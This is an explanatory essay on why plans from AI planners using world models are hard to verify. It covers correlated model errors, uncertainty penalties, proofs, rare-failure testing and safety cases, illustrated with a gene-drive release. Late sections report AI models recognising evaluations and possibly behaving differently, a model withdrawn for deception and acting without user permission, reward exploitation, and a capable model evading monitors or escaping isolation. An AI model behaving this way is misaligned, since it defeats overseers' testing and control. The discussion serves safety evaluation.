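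A pass mark can be very misleading when the models share errors. Suppose the ministry sets the mark so high that a randomly chosen plan with no real value would reach it only 5% of the time. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.5, the plan that the planner's model scores highest out of a million such plans will reach the mark about 82% of the time.

### Why two models make the same errors

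Models can share errors for several reasons:

- **Data.** Two teams may fit their models to the same field survey, so a miscounted district misleads both.
- **Physics or biology.** Both models may use the same equation for how far mosquitoes fly.
- **Omissions.** Both teams may leave out the same thing, such as a fish that feeds on mosquito larvae.

Separate data can't fix an omission if the event has never happened. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that rare faults and safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that shared data and internal representations can make a model and its evaluator fail together. It concludes that an evaluator's evidence is worth more when the evaluator is more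 independent of the system it evaluates.

The correlation r also leaves out any error that is the same for every plan. If both models are built on the false assumption that malaria parasites won't adapt to the engineered mosquitoes, their scores for every release scheme will be too high by a similar amount. The second score won't reveal this error even if r is zero.

A plan can score well on two measures and still fail if both rely on the same wrong prediction. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) describes a planner that compares the predicted final state with the goal twice, once in the model's internal representation and once after translating the state into a physical description. The whole system raised average success on four simulated tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%, but it also changed how the planner searched, so the second score can't account for all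 of the gain. Both scores rely on the same prediction, so if the model wrongly predicts that a block will slide to its target, both will be good.

Jia and colleagues found a case where the model's predictions were clearly the problem. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they applied the planner's usual score to the outcomes that plans actually produced, and a successful plan scored better than a failed one 94% of the time. When they applied the same score to the outcomes the model predicted, this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing.

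*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the errors of different models are correlated. The study took 128 plans from the last stage of a planner's search, ran them all in a simulator, and compared the errors that several versions of a world model made on the best tenth. The correlation was between 0.72 and 1 when the versions differed only in their random training seed, and between 0.68 and 0.87 when their training methods differed too. Even at a correlation of 0.68, the best of a million plans would keep 3.3 of its 4.86 standard deviations in the second score.

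Separately built models may do better. All the versions started from the same published model and received only 1,500 further training updates, so they had little chance to diverge. The ministry could ask two institutes to build their models from scratch, but it would still need to find out how independent those models are.

### Probing for shared errors

The most direct way to estimate the correlation between the two models' errors is to run both models on cases with known results, such as past spraying campaigns. The cases should include plans produced by a search, because the model Liu and colleagues studied was far too optimistic about such plans and only slightly too optimistic about recorded ones. A small set of cases gives only a rough estimate. With 20 cases and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.77.

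The ministry can also test the second model by deliberately removing a known process, such as resistance to insecticide, from the planner's model. It then lets the planner search and checks whether the second model catches the plan that exploits the gap. This shows whether the second model can detect faults that somebody thought of, but it provides no evidence about processes that neither team knows.

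The ministry can also compare the winning plan's two scores. If the second is much lower than the first, at least one model is wrong about the plan. If it is about as high, either the forecast was accurate or both models share the error, and the ministry can't determine which from the scores.

### Searching until a plan passes

A second model stays independent only if the planner can't search it too. Suppose the ministry rejects a plan that fails the second model, and the planner submits another. If the models' errors are independent and a worthless plan passes 5% of the time, the chance that at least one worthless plan passes is

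1 − 0.95ᵏ

after k submissions. That is 51% after 14 submissions and 99.4% after 100. The best second score out of 100 equally good plans is too high by 2.51 standard deviations, just like the winning score in any other search of that size. If the submissions are close variants of one another, their errors are similar and the chance rises more slowly.

The ministry can reduce the risk of approving a worthless plan by fixing the number of submissions in advance and making the pass mark stricter. With 14 submissions, for example, it could set a mark that a worthless plan would reach only 0.36% of the time. Even if all 14 plans were worthless, the chance of any passing would then be below 5%. The ministry should also record every rejection, because a pass on the first attempt is better evidence that a plan is sound than a pass on the fourteenth.

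If the second model finds a real fault, the ministry will want to explain it to the planner so that the planner can fix it. But the repaired plan will then have been designed partly to score well on the second model, so that model's new score is no longer an independent check. The ministry can avoid this by keeping a third model in reserve for one final score.

### Penalising disagreement

A planner can also use several models during the search and avoid plans on which they disagree. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced this approach for systems that have to learn from recorded data without trying anything new. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it, the planner replaces the predicted reward for each action with

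r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the predicted reward for taking action a in situation s, u(s, a) measures how uncertain the model is there, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Planners usually measure u by the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task.

Yu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does about as well as any policy that stays where u is small. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation.) The proof requires u to be at least as large as the model's actual error everywhere. Disagreement among models comes with no such promise, as a small example with λ = 1 shows:

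| Plan | Forecasts of five models | Average | Standard deviation | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar spraying schedule | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| Release scheme on which the models disagree | −6, 4, 10, 22, 30 | 12 | 12.8 | −0.8 |
| Release scheme that every model overrates | 29, 30, 30, 30, 31 | 30 | 0.6 | 29.4 |

The penalty correctly removes the scheme on which the models' estimates diverge. But it hardly affects the scheme that all the models overrate, which wins easily even if its true value is −20. A planner that searches for a high penalised score favours plans that every model rates highly, including those that all the models overrate. With a large enough search, the penalty may steer the planner toward these overrated plans.

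Adding models to the ensemble doesn't solve this. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, the average of M models has an error with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 + 0.2/M)

times that of a single model. With three models the factor is 0.93, and it never falls below 0.89 however many the ministry commissions.

Another version of the penalty is based on a plan's distance from the data instead of on disagreement between the models. It can catch an error that all the models make far from the data, where they may agree only because they extrapolate in the same way, but not an error they share close to the data. No gene drive has been released before, so the penalty would probably reject every scheme, and the ministry would learn little about which was better.

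#### Where the penalty fails in practice

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses an ensemble penalty to train real robots from recorded data, and argues that the penalty makes this training safer and more reliable. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the method's uncertainty estimates using its published code and recordings of a four-legged robot. The disagreement among the method's five predictors ranked errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and actual error over 100 steps, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

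The disagreement was much too small, though. If it measured the error correctly, about 68% of errors would be no larger than one standard deviation of the predictions. At 100 steps, only 4.6% were. Singh attributes this partly to the predictors sharing most of a neural network, so they can disagree only about information that the shared part has kept. The code also starts all five from the same averaged prediction at each step, which stops their disagreements from building up. When each predictor continued from its own predictions instead, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose to 33%.

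A planner could multiply the disagreement by a larger λ, but one multiplier can't fix an understatement that changes with the length of the plan. Singh also tried a separate multiplier for each length. On the published model, this corrected the share of errors within one standard deviation but not within two, so large errors, which matter most to the ministry, remained more common than the estimate implied. Singh tested only one robot with one way of walking and didn't train a policy, so the results don't show how much damage the understatement would do. Until someone measures that, the ministry can reasonably use disagreement to decide which plans need the closest review, but not to set a safety margin.

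Too strong a penalty can also make plans worse. Lu and colleagues found that the average of three versions of a model chose better plans than a single version in 16 of 18 comparisons. When they added a disagreement penalty, that number fell to 14 at a weight of 0.5, 12 at a weight of 1 and 11 at a weight of 2. But on one task where the planner could revise its plan along the way, a penalty weight of 1 raised the success rate from 90.8% to 92.0%. A one-shot plan can't be revised, so it is closer to the first case.

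A penalty on disagreement can also fall on real randomness in the world instead of the model's ignorance. The variance of an ensemble mixes the two, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). A spraying schedule that depends on next year's rainfall could therefore receive the same penalty as a release that nobody understands. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that disagreement usually rises with prediction error, but reports that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make the resulting policies worse.

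A system trained to be cautious may not stay cautious if it keeps learning afterwards. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on recorded data exploited their reward measure more when training continued with new data. That setting is very different from a mosquito release, but the finding is a reason to check the exact version of the planner that produced the plan.

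### Proving that a plan is safe

Scores and penalties give the ministry only an estimate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger guarantee for AI systems that could do serious harm. It requires three components: a world model, a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification.

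A proof that covers every plan the planner may propose has an advantage over a high score, because no amount of search can find an exception within the model. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade, which they attribute to better theory. But engineers could also learn from many collapsed bridges, so the comparison is less encouraging for a plan with no earlier attempts.

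The guarantee holds only with respect to the world model, as their definition states. Let p be the proven limit on the probability of harm if the model is adequate, and q the probability that it is inadequate in a way that matters. Then

probability of harm in the world ≤ p + q.

If the proof gives a limit of one in a million but the ministry thinks there is a 2% chance (q) that the model leaves out something important, the overall limit is still about 2%. A better proof would make almost no difference, so the ministry should work on reducing q, which the proof can't do.

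Assumptions can enter in less obvious ways. Dalrymple and colleagues give a standard engineering calculation in which two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses. If the failures are independent, the components fail together at most once in n² uses. With n = 100, that is 1 in 10,000. But if half of each component's failures come from a common cause, such as fog that blinds both sensors on a car, they fail together about once in 200 uses. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and only evidence about the sensors can show whether their failures are independent.

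Dalrymple and colleagues try to narrow the gap by requiring the world model to include every future effect that bears on safety, and to err on the side of caution where possible. For instance, the verifier might prove that a gene drive can't cross a mountain range as long as no mosquito travels more than 20 kilometres in its lifetime. The ministry then needs evidence only that 20 kilometres is a safe upper limit, including for insects carried by wind or trucks, and field biologists can investigate that.

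*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about software agents rather than a reply to this proposal, raises a more general objection. Proving that a model represents the world correctly requires a formal description of the world, which is itself a model. Expanding the model raises the same question about the larger one. Formal work can expose assumptions and narrow the gap between model and world, but it can't certify that no gap remains. A model that is adequate today can also become inadequate when the world changes.

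This means a proof can't fully substitute for evidence about the world, but it doesn't refute the proposal, whose guarantee was only meant to cover the model. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* makes an exception for cases where people have explicitly limited both the goal and the relevant part of the world. A program on an isolated computer may come close to meeting this condition, and a caged trial of a gene drive might too, but a gene drive that spreads through a region does not.

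### An imperfect model will rank some plans the wrong way round

Perhaps the ministry doesn't need an accurate forecast if its model at least puts plans in the right order. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, study whether it can count on this. They call a model exploitable if two policies exist that the model and the world rank in opposite orders. Writing J for a policy's expected total reward, this means that for some policies A and B,

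J_model(A) > J_model(B) and J_world(B) > J_world(A).

A planner that trusts the model will then prefer A although B is better.

They prove that this is essentially unavoidable when the planner's options include at least one policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless the policies have exactly the same ranking in the model as in the world, or all have equal value in one of the two.

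On these large sets, the theorem rules out even a crude model that sometimes treats two policies as equally good when one is better, but never ranks the worse one first. The proof considers every small change to a policy. If some change improves the policy in the model but makes it worse in the world, the model ranks that pair in the wrong order. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the model's ranking must be identical to the true one. Limiting the planner to policies that are close to the best, or that nearly always take one particular action, doesn't avoid the problem.

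The theorem doesn't show how large the reversals are or whether the planner will choose one of the misranked policies. It also doesn't cover finite lists of policies, however long, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no general conditions that rule out reversals on those lists. The results assume a finite number of situations and actions, which considerably simplifies the mosquito case.

#### A safe planning horizon

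A tiny reversal may not matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a weaker requirement. A model is ε-exploitable only if A's value exceeds B's by more than ε in the model, while B's value exceeds A's by more than ε in the world. They then calculate how far ahead a planner can look before such reversals become possible.

Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any next event, after any action in any situation. If h is the planning horizon in steps, the two values of any one policy differ by at most

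B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

A reversal of more than ε in both rankings requires errors that add up to more than 2ε across the two policies. Each error is at most B, so no such reversal can happen if B ≤ ε. Solving for h gives the safe horizon:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. Strictly, h is an effective horizon, because the theory gradually discounts later rewards instead of stopping at a fixed step.

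| Largest error in a one-step probability (δ) | Safe horizon with ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.001 | 33 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |

A planner therefore needs a model about a hundred times more accurate to look ten times further ahead. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 steps in the example. The tolerance is fixed at 1, but the total reward at stake grows with the horizon. If the ministry instead tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the largest possible total, so that B ≤ 0.1h, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/(9δ), or about 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and 112 at δ = 0.001.

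The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, as an example with an irreversible loss proves. One action is always safe, and the other has a probability δ at each step of ending all future reward. The model swaps the two actions. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the safe policy is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the model values the risky policy higher by exactly 1.

The formula is hard to use mainly because nobody knows δ for a real release. δ is the model's largest error in any situation, including those the planner has never seen, so average accuracy can't establish it. If the model assigns zero probability to an event that is certain to happen in some situation, δ is 1 and the safe horizon with ε = 1 falls to two steps. Meeting the limit also doesn't guarantee that the chosen policy is close to the best. If the model rates two policies as about equal, the planner could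 still choose one that is worse by up to 2ε. The formula is most useful for rejecting claims, since a promoter who relies on a long forecast should be able to explain how the model could be accurate enough to support it.

### Certificates for trusting a model

A limit based on the worst error anywhere in the model may be too strict for a planner that uses only a small part of it, but overall accuracy is too weak a test. When Lu and colleagues trained their models further, prediction error fell by 23% on both a block-pushing task and a cube-moving task. On the block-pushing task, this closed half the gap between the plans the planner chose and those it would have chosen if it had known the real outcomes. On the cube-moving task, the choices didn't improve, because most of the correction was to errors that affected all plans alike.

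Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, propose a certificate that tests whether the model is good enough for the decisions a planner makes with it. They compare the planner with the simple policy of always taking some fixed action b:

certificate for b = predicted advantage over b − (estimated model error × support gap).

The support gap measures how poorly the training data cover the comparison. If the planner always takes action a, and a and b make up shares p and q of the recorded actions, the gap is √(1/p + 1/q). The planner passes if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every fixed action.

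Suppose the model predicts an advantage of 0.30, its estimated error is 0.05, and b makes up a quarter of the recorded actions:

| Share of recorded actions that match the planner's choice | Support gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 10.2 | −0.21 |
| 0.1% | 31.7 | −1.28 |
| 0 | infinite | cannot pass |

The predicted advantage is the same in every row. The certificate falls because the average error in the data can be small even when the error is very large for an action that rarely appears in the data.

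Kim and colleagues tested the check on simulated physics, a simulated robot arm, and tabletop pushing in simulation and on real videos. Decisions that passed had an average regret (lost value) of 0.06 in simulated tabletop pushing and 0.07 in robot-arm tasks involving contact. Decisions that failed averaged 0.38 in both. How realistic the model's videos looked did not show which decisions were good. In one case, a sharp video showed the arm reaching its target, but the action failed in the actual run, while a blurred video from another model led to the best available action.

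These results show that the certificate can sort decisions, although some of those that passed may have been easier. The full method also uses the certificate to decide when to retrain the model, run more simulations or collect data. With the same amount of data, its regret was 10–25% lower than that of the best rule that scores each action by a cautious lower estimate of its value. Its regret was 41–64% lower than that of several methods based on search or policy learning.

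The guarantee is fairly modest. It compares the planner only with fixed actions, and it relies on estimates of the model's error and of how often the data contain each action. Kim and colleagues estimate the error from recorded cases they set aside, so the estimate can't include a disaster that never appeared in the recordings. An average regret of 0.06 gives no useful bound on how often a decision that passes will be catastrophic.

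When too little data causes a failure, the method collects more by executing the rarely recorded actions, then retrains the model. With a robot arm, this takes some extra recordings. For the ministry, the missing action is releasing a gene drive into the wild, so it can't collect the data without carrying out the plan.

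## How much testing can show about a rare disaster

The ministry can at least test the engineered mosquitoes in cages, but a hundred trials without a problem would rule out much less than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

Let each trial have the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

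(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The ministry's hundred trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of almost 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the ministry needs about 30,000 clean trials. If each trial takes three months and the ministry runs 100 at a time, the testing takes 75 years. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the ministry needs about 47,000 trials in total.

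A plan that meets the target can still fail the test. With a true failure rate just under 1 in 10,000, it would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. A plan with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the ministry is trying to show, would have a 74% chance of passing.

Treating the upper bound as a best estimate can mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The old agent caused them in about 0.15% of patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. But a reviewer who expects the two agents to be similar might start with a prior that averages 0.15% and puts a 95% chance on a rate below 0.75%. The 167 patients without a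 serious reaction then bring the average down to 0.022% and the upper bound to 0.11%.

Someone who starts from ignorance still has to choose a prior. Winkler and colleagues show that the priors statisticians commonly use to express ignorance give upper bounds from nearly zero to 1.8% on the same data. The radiologists could instead base a prior on the old agent.

Smith and Winkler, who later named the optimizer's curse, became interested in this problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's supposedly cautious upper bound as the false-positive rate made the danger look smaller, giving her less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, compared with about 5% using the average of their own posterior distribution.

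When the ministry compares the release with bed nets, it should likewise use the average failure rate rather than the upper bound. If it starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the average after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), about a third of the upper bound.

### Critical software

Engineers who build flight-control software face a much stricter target than the ministry. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the usual requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years.

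*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, or over a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

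Testers normally fix the faults they find, so they can try to extrapolate the improvement instead of waiting. Butler and Finelli did this with data on six programs. In one of them, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. At that pace the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up early, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, 12 times as much testing raised the estimated average time between failures less than fourfold.

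Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. As with the ministry's second model, nobody can take independence for granted. If joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and still have a 92% chance of seeing none. They might then wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program in an experiment where joint failures were common enough to count, and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

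Littlewood and Strigini also ask how confident a reviewer would have to be before the test. With one prior meant to express ignorance, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. Suppose the requirement is a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, a reviewer who reaches that figure after 1,000 hours without a failure must have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

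The developer's record can supply some of that prior belief, but not much. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the reviewer knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing. A good record and a clean test together support a stronger claim than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini don't think the combination can close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

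Some engineers are more optimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In their retrospective *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to every system. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, and Littlewood and Strigini think the main doubts are now whether the test setup is trustworthy and whether it correctly identifies failed runs.

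A planner could simulate 30,000 mosquito releases overnight, but those would be trials of its own world model. Cage trials are much slower, but they involve whatever real biology fits in a cage, including things the modellers forgot. The ministry also doesn't need an airliner's level of reliability. If it would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, 3,000 trials without a disaster would be enough, provided each one closely resembled the release.

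### When the trials differ from real use

That condition is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the formula. The rule of three assumes that the trials are random draws from the circumstances the plan will actually meet. If they cover only a share s of those circumstances and provide no information about the rest, the most the ministry can claim is

chance of failure ≤ s × 3/n + (1 − s).

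With 30,000 clean trials and s = 99%, the limit is about 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% given by the rule of three. Another million clean trials would hardly change it. For a failure that requires a whole region's mosquitoes, predators and weather, s is zero and cage trials set no limit.

The trials also have to be independent. If the ministry stocks 30,000 cages from one laboratory colony, and that colony lacks a gene common in wild mosquitoes, every trial omits that gene.

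Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that they knew of no way to convert a test result from one environment to another.

Searching over many schemes can make the mismatch worse. Suppose a planner compares a million otherwise equally good schemes, and 1% of them contain a fault that does no harm in a cage. The world model wrongly scores the fault as an advantage, raising the forecast by three standard deviations of its usual error. The scheme with the highest forecast will then almost certainly contain the fault, although 99% of the candidates don't. Cage trials of that scheme will never reveal the fault, but testing a random sample of schemes in the wild probably would.

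An AI system can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked language models to tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

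A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But if it does behave differently, its clean trials are evidence only of how it behaves when it recognises a test, and applying the rule of three to them doesn't bound its failure rate in deployment. A ministry that relies on an AI planner has this problem when it tests the planner, even if its mosquito trials are sound.

Tests can also miss failures because they are too short or too simple. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. When staff used it internally, it failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted, so running many short tests is a poor substitute for testing it on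 long tasks.

### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

Some engineers have to vouch for systems they can't fully test. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992, but its weapons laboratories still assess every year whether the stockpile would work. They use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU).

The laboratories divide a weapon's operation into steps and choose quantities that have to stay within certain limits for each step to work. For example, the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon has to release enough energy to set off the second. The margin M is the difference between the best estimate of that energy and the minimum needed. The uncertainty U is a measure of how far off the estimate and the minimum could be. If the best estimate is 8 units, the minimum is 5 and the uncertainty is 1.5, then

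M/U = (8 − 5)/1.5 = 2.

A ratio below 1 means that the uncertainty is larger than the margin, so the step might not work.

Computer simulations provide much of the best estimate. Scientists check them against records of more than 1,000 past explosions and against new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, such as taking X-ray images of an imploding mock-up. To estimate U, they vary the uncertain inputs across plausible ranges and compare the simulations with past results to see how large the errors were. Expert judgment covers some of the rest.

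When the ratio of margin to uncertainty is too low, the laboratories can reduce the uncertainty with more research or increase the margin. They can increase the margin, for example, by replacing the tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the first stage, before too much of it decays. A larger margin protects against many kinds of error, including some nobody has identified.

In a 2009 report, a National Academies committee called QMU sound and valuable but found that the laboratories defined and applied it in different ways. Suppose M/U is 2. With normal errors, the step has a 2.3% chance of failing if U is one standard deviation, but only about a 1 in 30,000 chance if U is two. If U is two standard deviations and the errors have Laplace tails, the chance is about 1 in 570. An approver therefore can't work out how likely failure is from a ratio of 2 alone.

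The committee also had doubts about U itself. The simulations represented some physical processes crudely or left them out, and there might be problems that nobody had thought of. The committee also wanted more attention to experiments that could validate the simulations. These criticisms would be more serious for a completely new design, because the evidence from the old explosions is strongest for weapons that closely resemble the ones that exploded.

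### Landing on Mars

Engineers can't rehearse a complete Mars landing on Earth, because the gravity is too strong and the air too thick. For the Curiosity rover, which a rocket-powered crane lowered to the surface in 2012, NASA tested the parts of the landing system separately. It opened the parachute in a wind tunnel and flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a jet. Engineers put what they knew about the parts into a simulation of the whole descent and ran it thousands of times with different winds, air densities and equipment errors.

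The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how a failure can get through such a programme. Engineers knew that the unfolding legs could set off the touchdown sensors, but the requirements didn't clearly state that the software had to ignore that signal. The lander could therefore crash even if its legs, sensors and engines all worked as designed. A ground test of the legs might have revealed the problem, but someone had wired the sensors incorrectly, and the engineers didn't repeat that part of the test after correcting the wiring.

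Europe's Schiaparelli lander crashed in 2016 after a different simulation error. It swung more violently under its parachute than engineers had expected, and an instrument that measured rotation stayed at its maximum reading for about a second. As a result, the software miscalculated the craft's orientation and computed that the craft was already below ground when it was about 3.7 kilometres up. The software then released the parachute and fired the engines for only a few seconds. Unlike the Mars Polar Lander, Schiaparelli had been transmitting, so investigators could reproduce the fault in a simulation. The simulation could have predicted the crash beforehand if engineers had included a violent enough swing.

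Component tests can leave out a real condition too. Two large experimental NASA parachutes tore apart in supersonic flights over the Pacific in 2014 and 2015, at loads that earlier tests suggested they could bear. The failures cast doubt on proving a parachute's strength at lower speeds. Before the Perseverance rover landed in 2021, NASA tested the rover's parachute design three times by launching it on a rocket and opening it at supersonic speed in the thin upper atmosphere. The last test put far more load on the parachute than engineers expected on Mars.

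NASA has landed six craft in a row on Mars since losing the Mars Polar Lander. On their own, six successes rule out only failure rates above 39%, at 95% confidence. NASA's confidence in the next landing therefore has to come mostly from physics, component tests and what it learned from earlier descents, and a new AI plan may have none of these.

| Source of confidence | US nuclear weapons | US Mars landings | A new plan from an AI planner |
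|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier full trials | More than 1,000 explosions | Ten landers since 1976, nine of them successful | Possibly none |
| Known physics | Mostly, with some gaps | Gravity and heating, but parachute opening less well | Often lacking where people, markets or ecosystems matter |
| Parts that engineers can test alone | Detonators, electronics, mock implosions | Parachutes, radar, engines | Only if the effects don't come mainly from interactions |

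Littlewood and Strigini's account of ordinary engineering suggests another reason these methods may not carry over. A bridge designer can build for twice the expected load because load is a single, measurable stress, and the chance of collapse rises fairly steadily as it increases. Software often fails on a particular combination of inputs, with no gradual warning and no obvious stress to build a margin against. An approver who receives a ratio of margin to uncertainty for an AI plan should therefore ask what quantity the margin measures, and whether failure sets in gradually as that quantity gets worse.

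### Safety cases

When direct tests aren't enough, developers can combine them with other evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that they are already common in aviation and nuclear power. The AI developer Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, so its ideal safety case would instead put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

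On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) Full safety cases are still an aspiration, and OpenAI concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

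OpenAI had just cancelled the release of that model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to act without the user's permission. Tests can be very good at finding common faults like these, but a safety case also has to address faults too rare to show up in tests.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists what a developer has to establish to get from training to safe deployment. The sketch concerns systems that learn through a debate game, and its argument has four claims:

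1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit ε during deployment, even as training continues.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

Testers can check an error rate by sampling, but the fourth claim depends on what the system is doing. An error rate of 1% may be fine for an assistant whose mistakes are small and easy to correct. For an irreversible release, one mistake might be enough to cause a disaster. The developer then has to either show that ε is tiny, which again requires tens of thousands of representative trials, or explain why another safeguard would stop the mistake from causing harm.

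An argument can fill some of the gaps that tests leave. If the ministry ran its trials only in dry conditions, biologists might have evidence that the drive spreads more slowly in wet ones, which would mean the trials covered the harder case. Engineers might show that two parts can't affect each other, so testing them separately is enough. Writing the argument down also lets outsiders examine its assumptions and look for the weakest one.

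A well-organised argument can't supply missing observations. If nobody knows how the drive behaves across a region, the argument leaves that unknown. Stating an assumption clearly doesn't make it more likely to be true, and the argument can't provide an estimate of the chance of a process that nobody has thought of.

By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to outside users. It also relies on several layers of protection, including isolated training environments and monitoring, so that one can catch what another misses. But the layers may not fail independently, so OpenAI can't multiply their failure rates together, just as Butler and Finelli couldn't with three versions of a program. A model capable enough to escape its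 isolated environment may also be better at evading the monitors.

A safety case can also turn into a list of good practices. Littlewood and Strigini describe this happening with airliner software. The body that wrote the certification guidelines concluded that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so it prescribed careful development and documentation instead. The requirement for an extremely low failure rate remained, but nothing demonstrated that the software met it.

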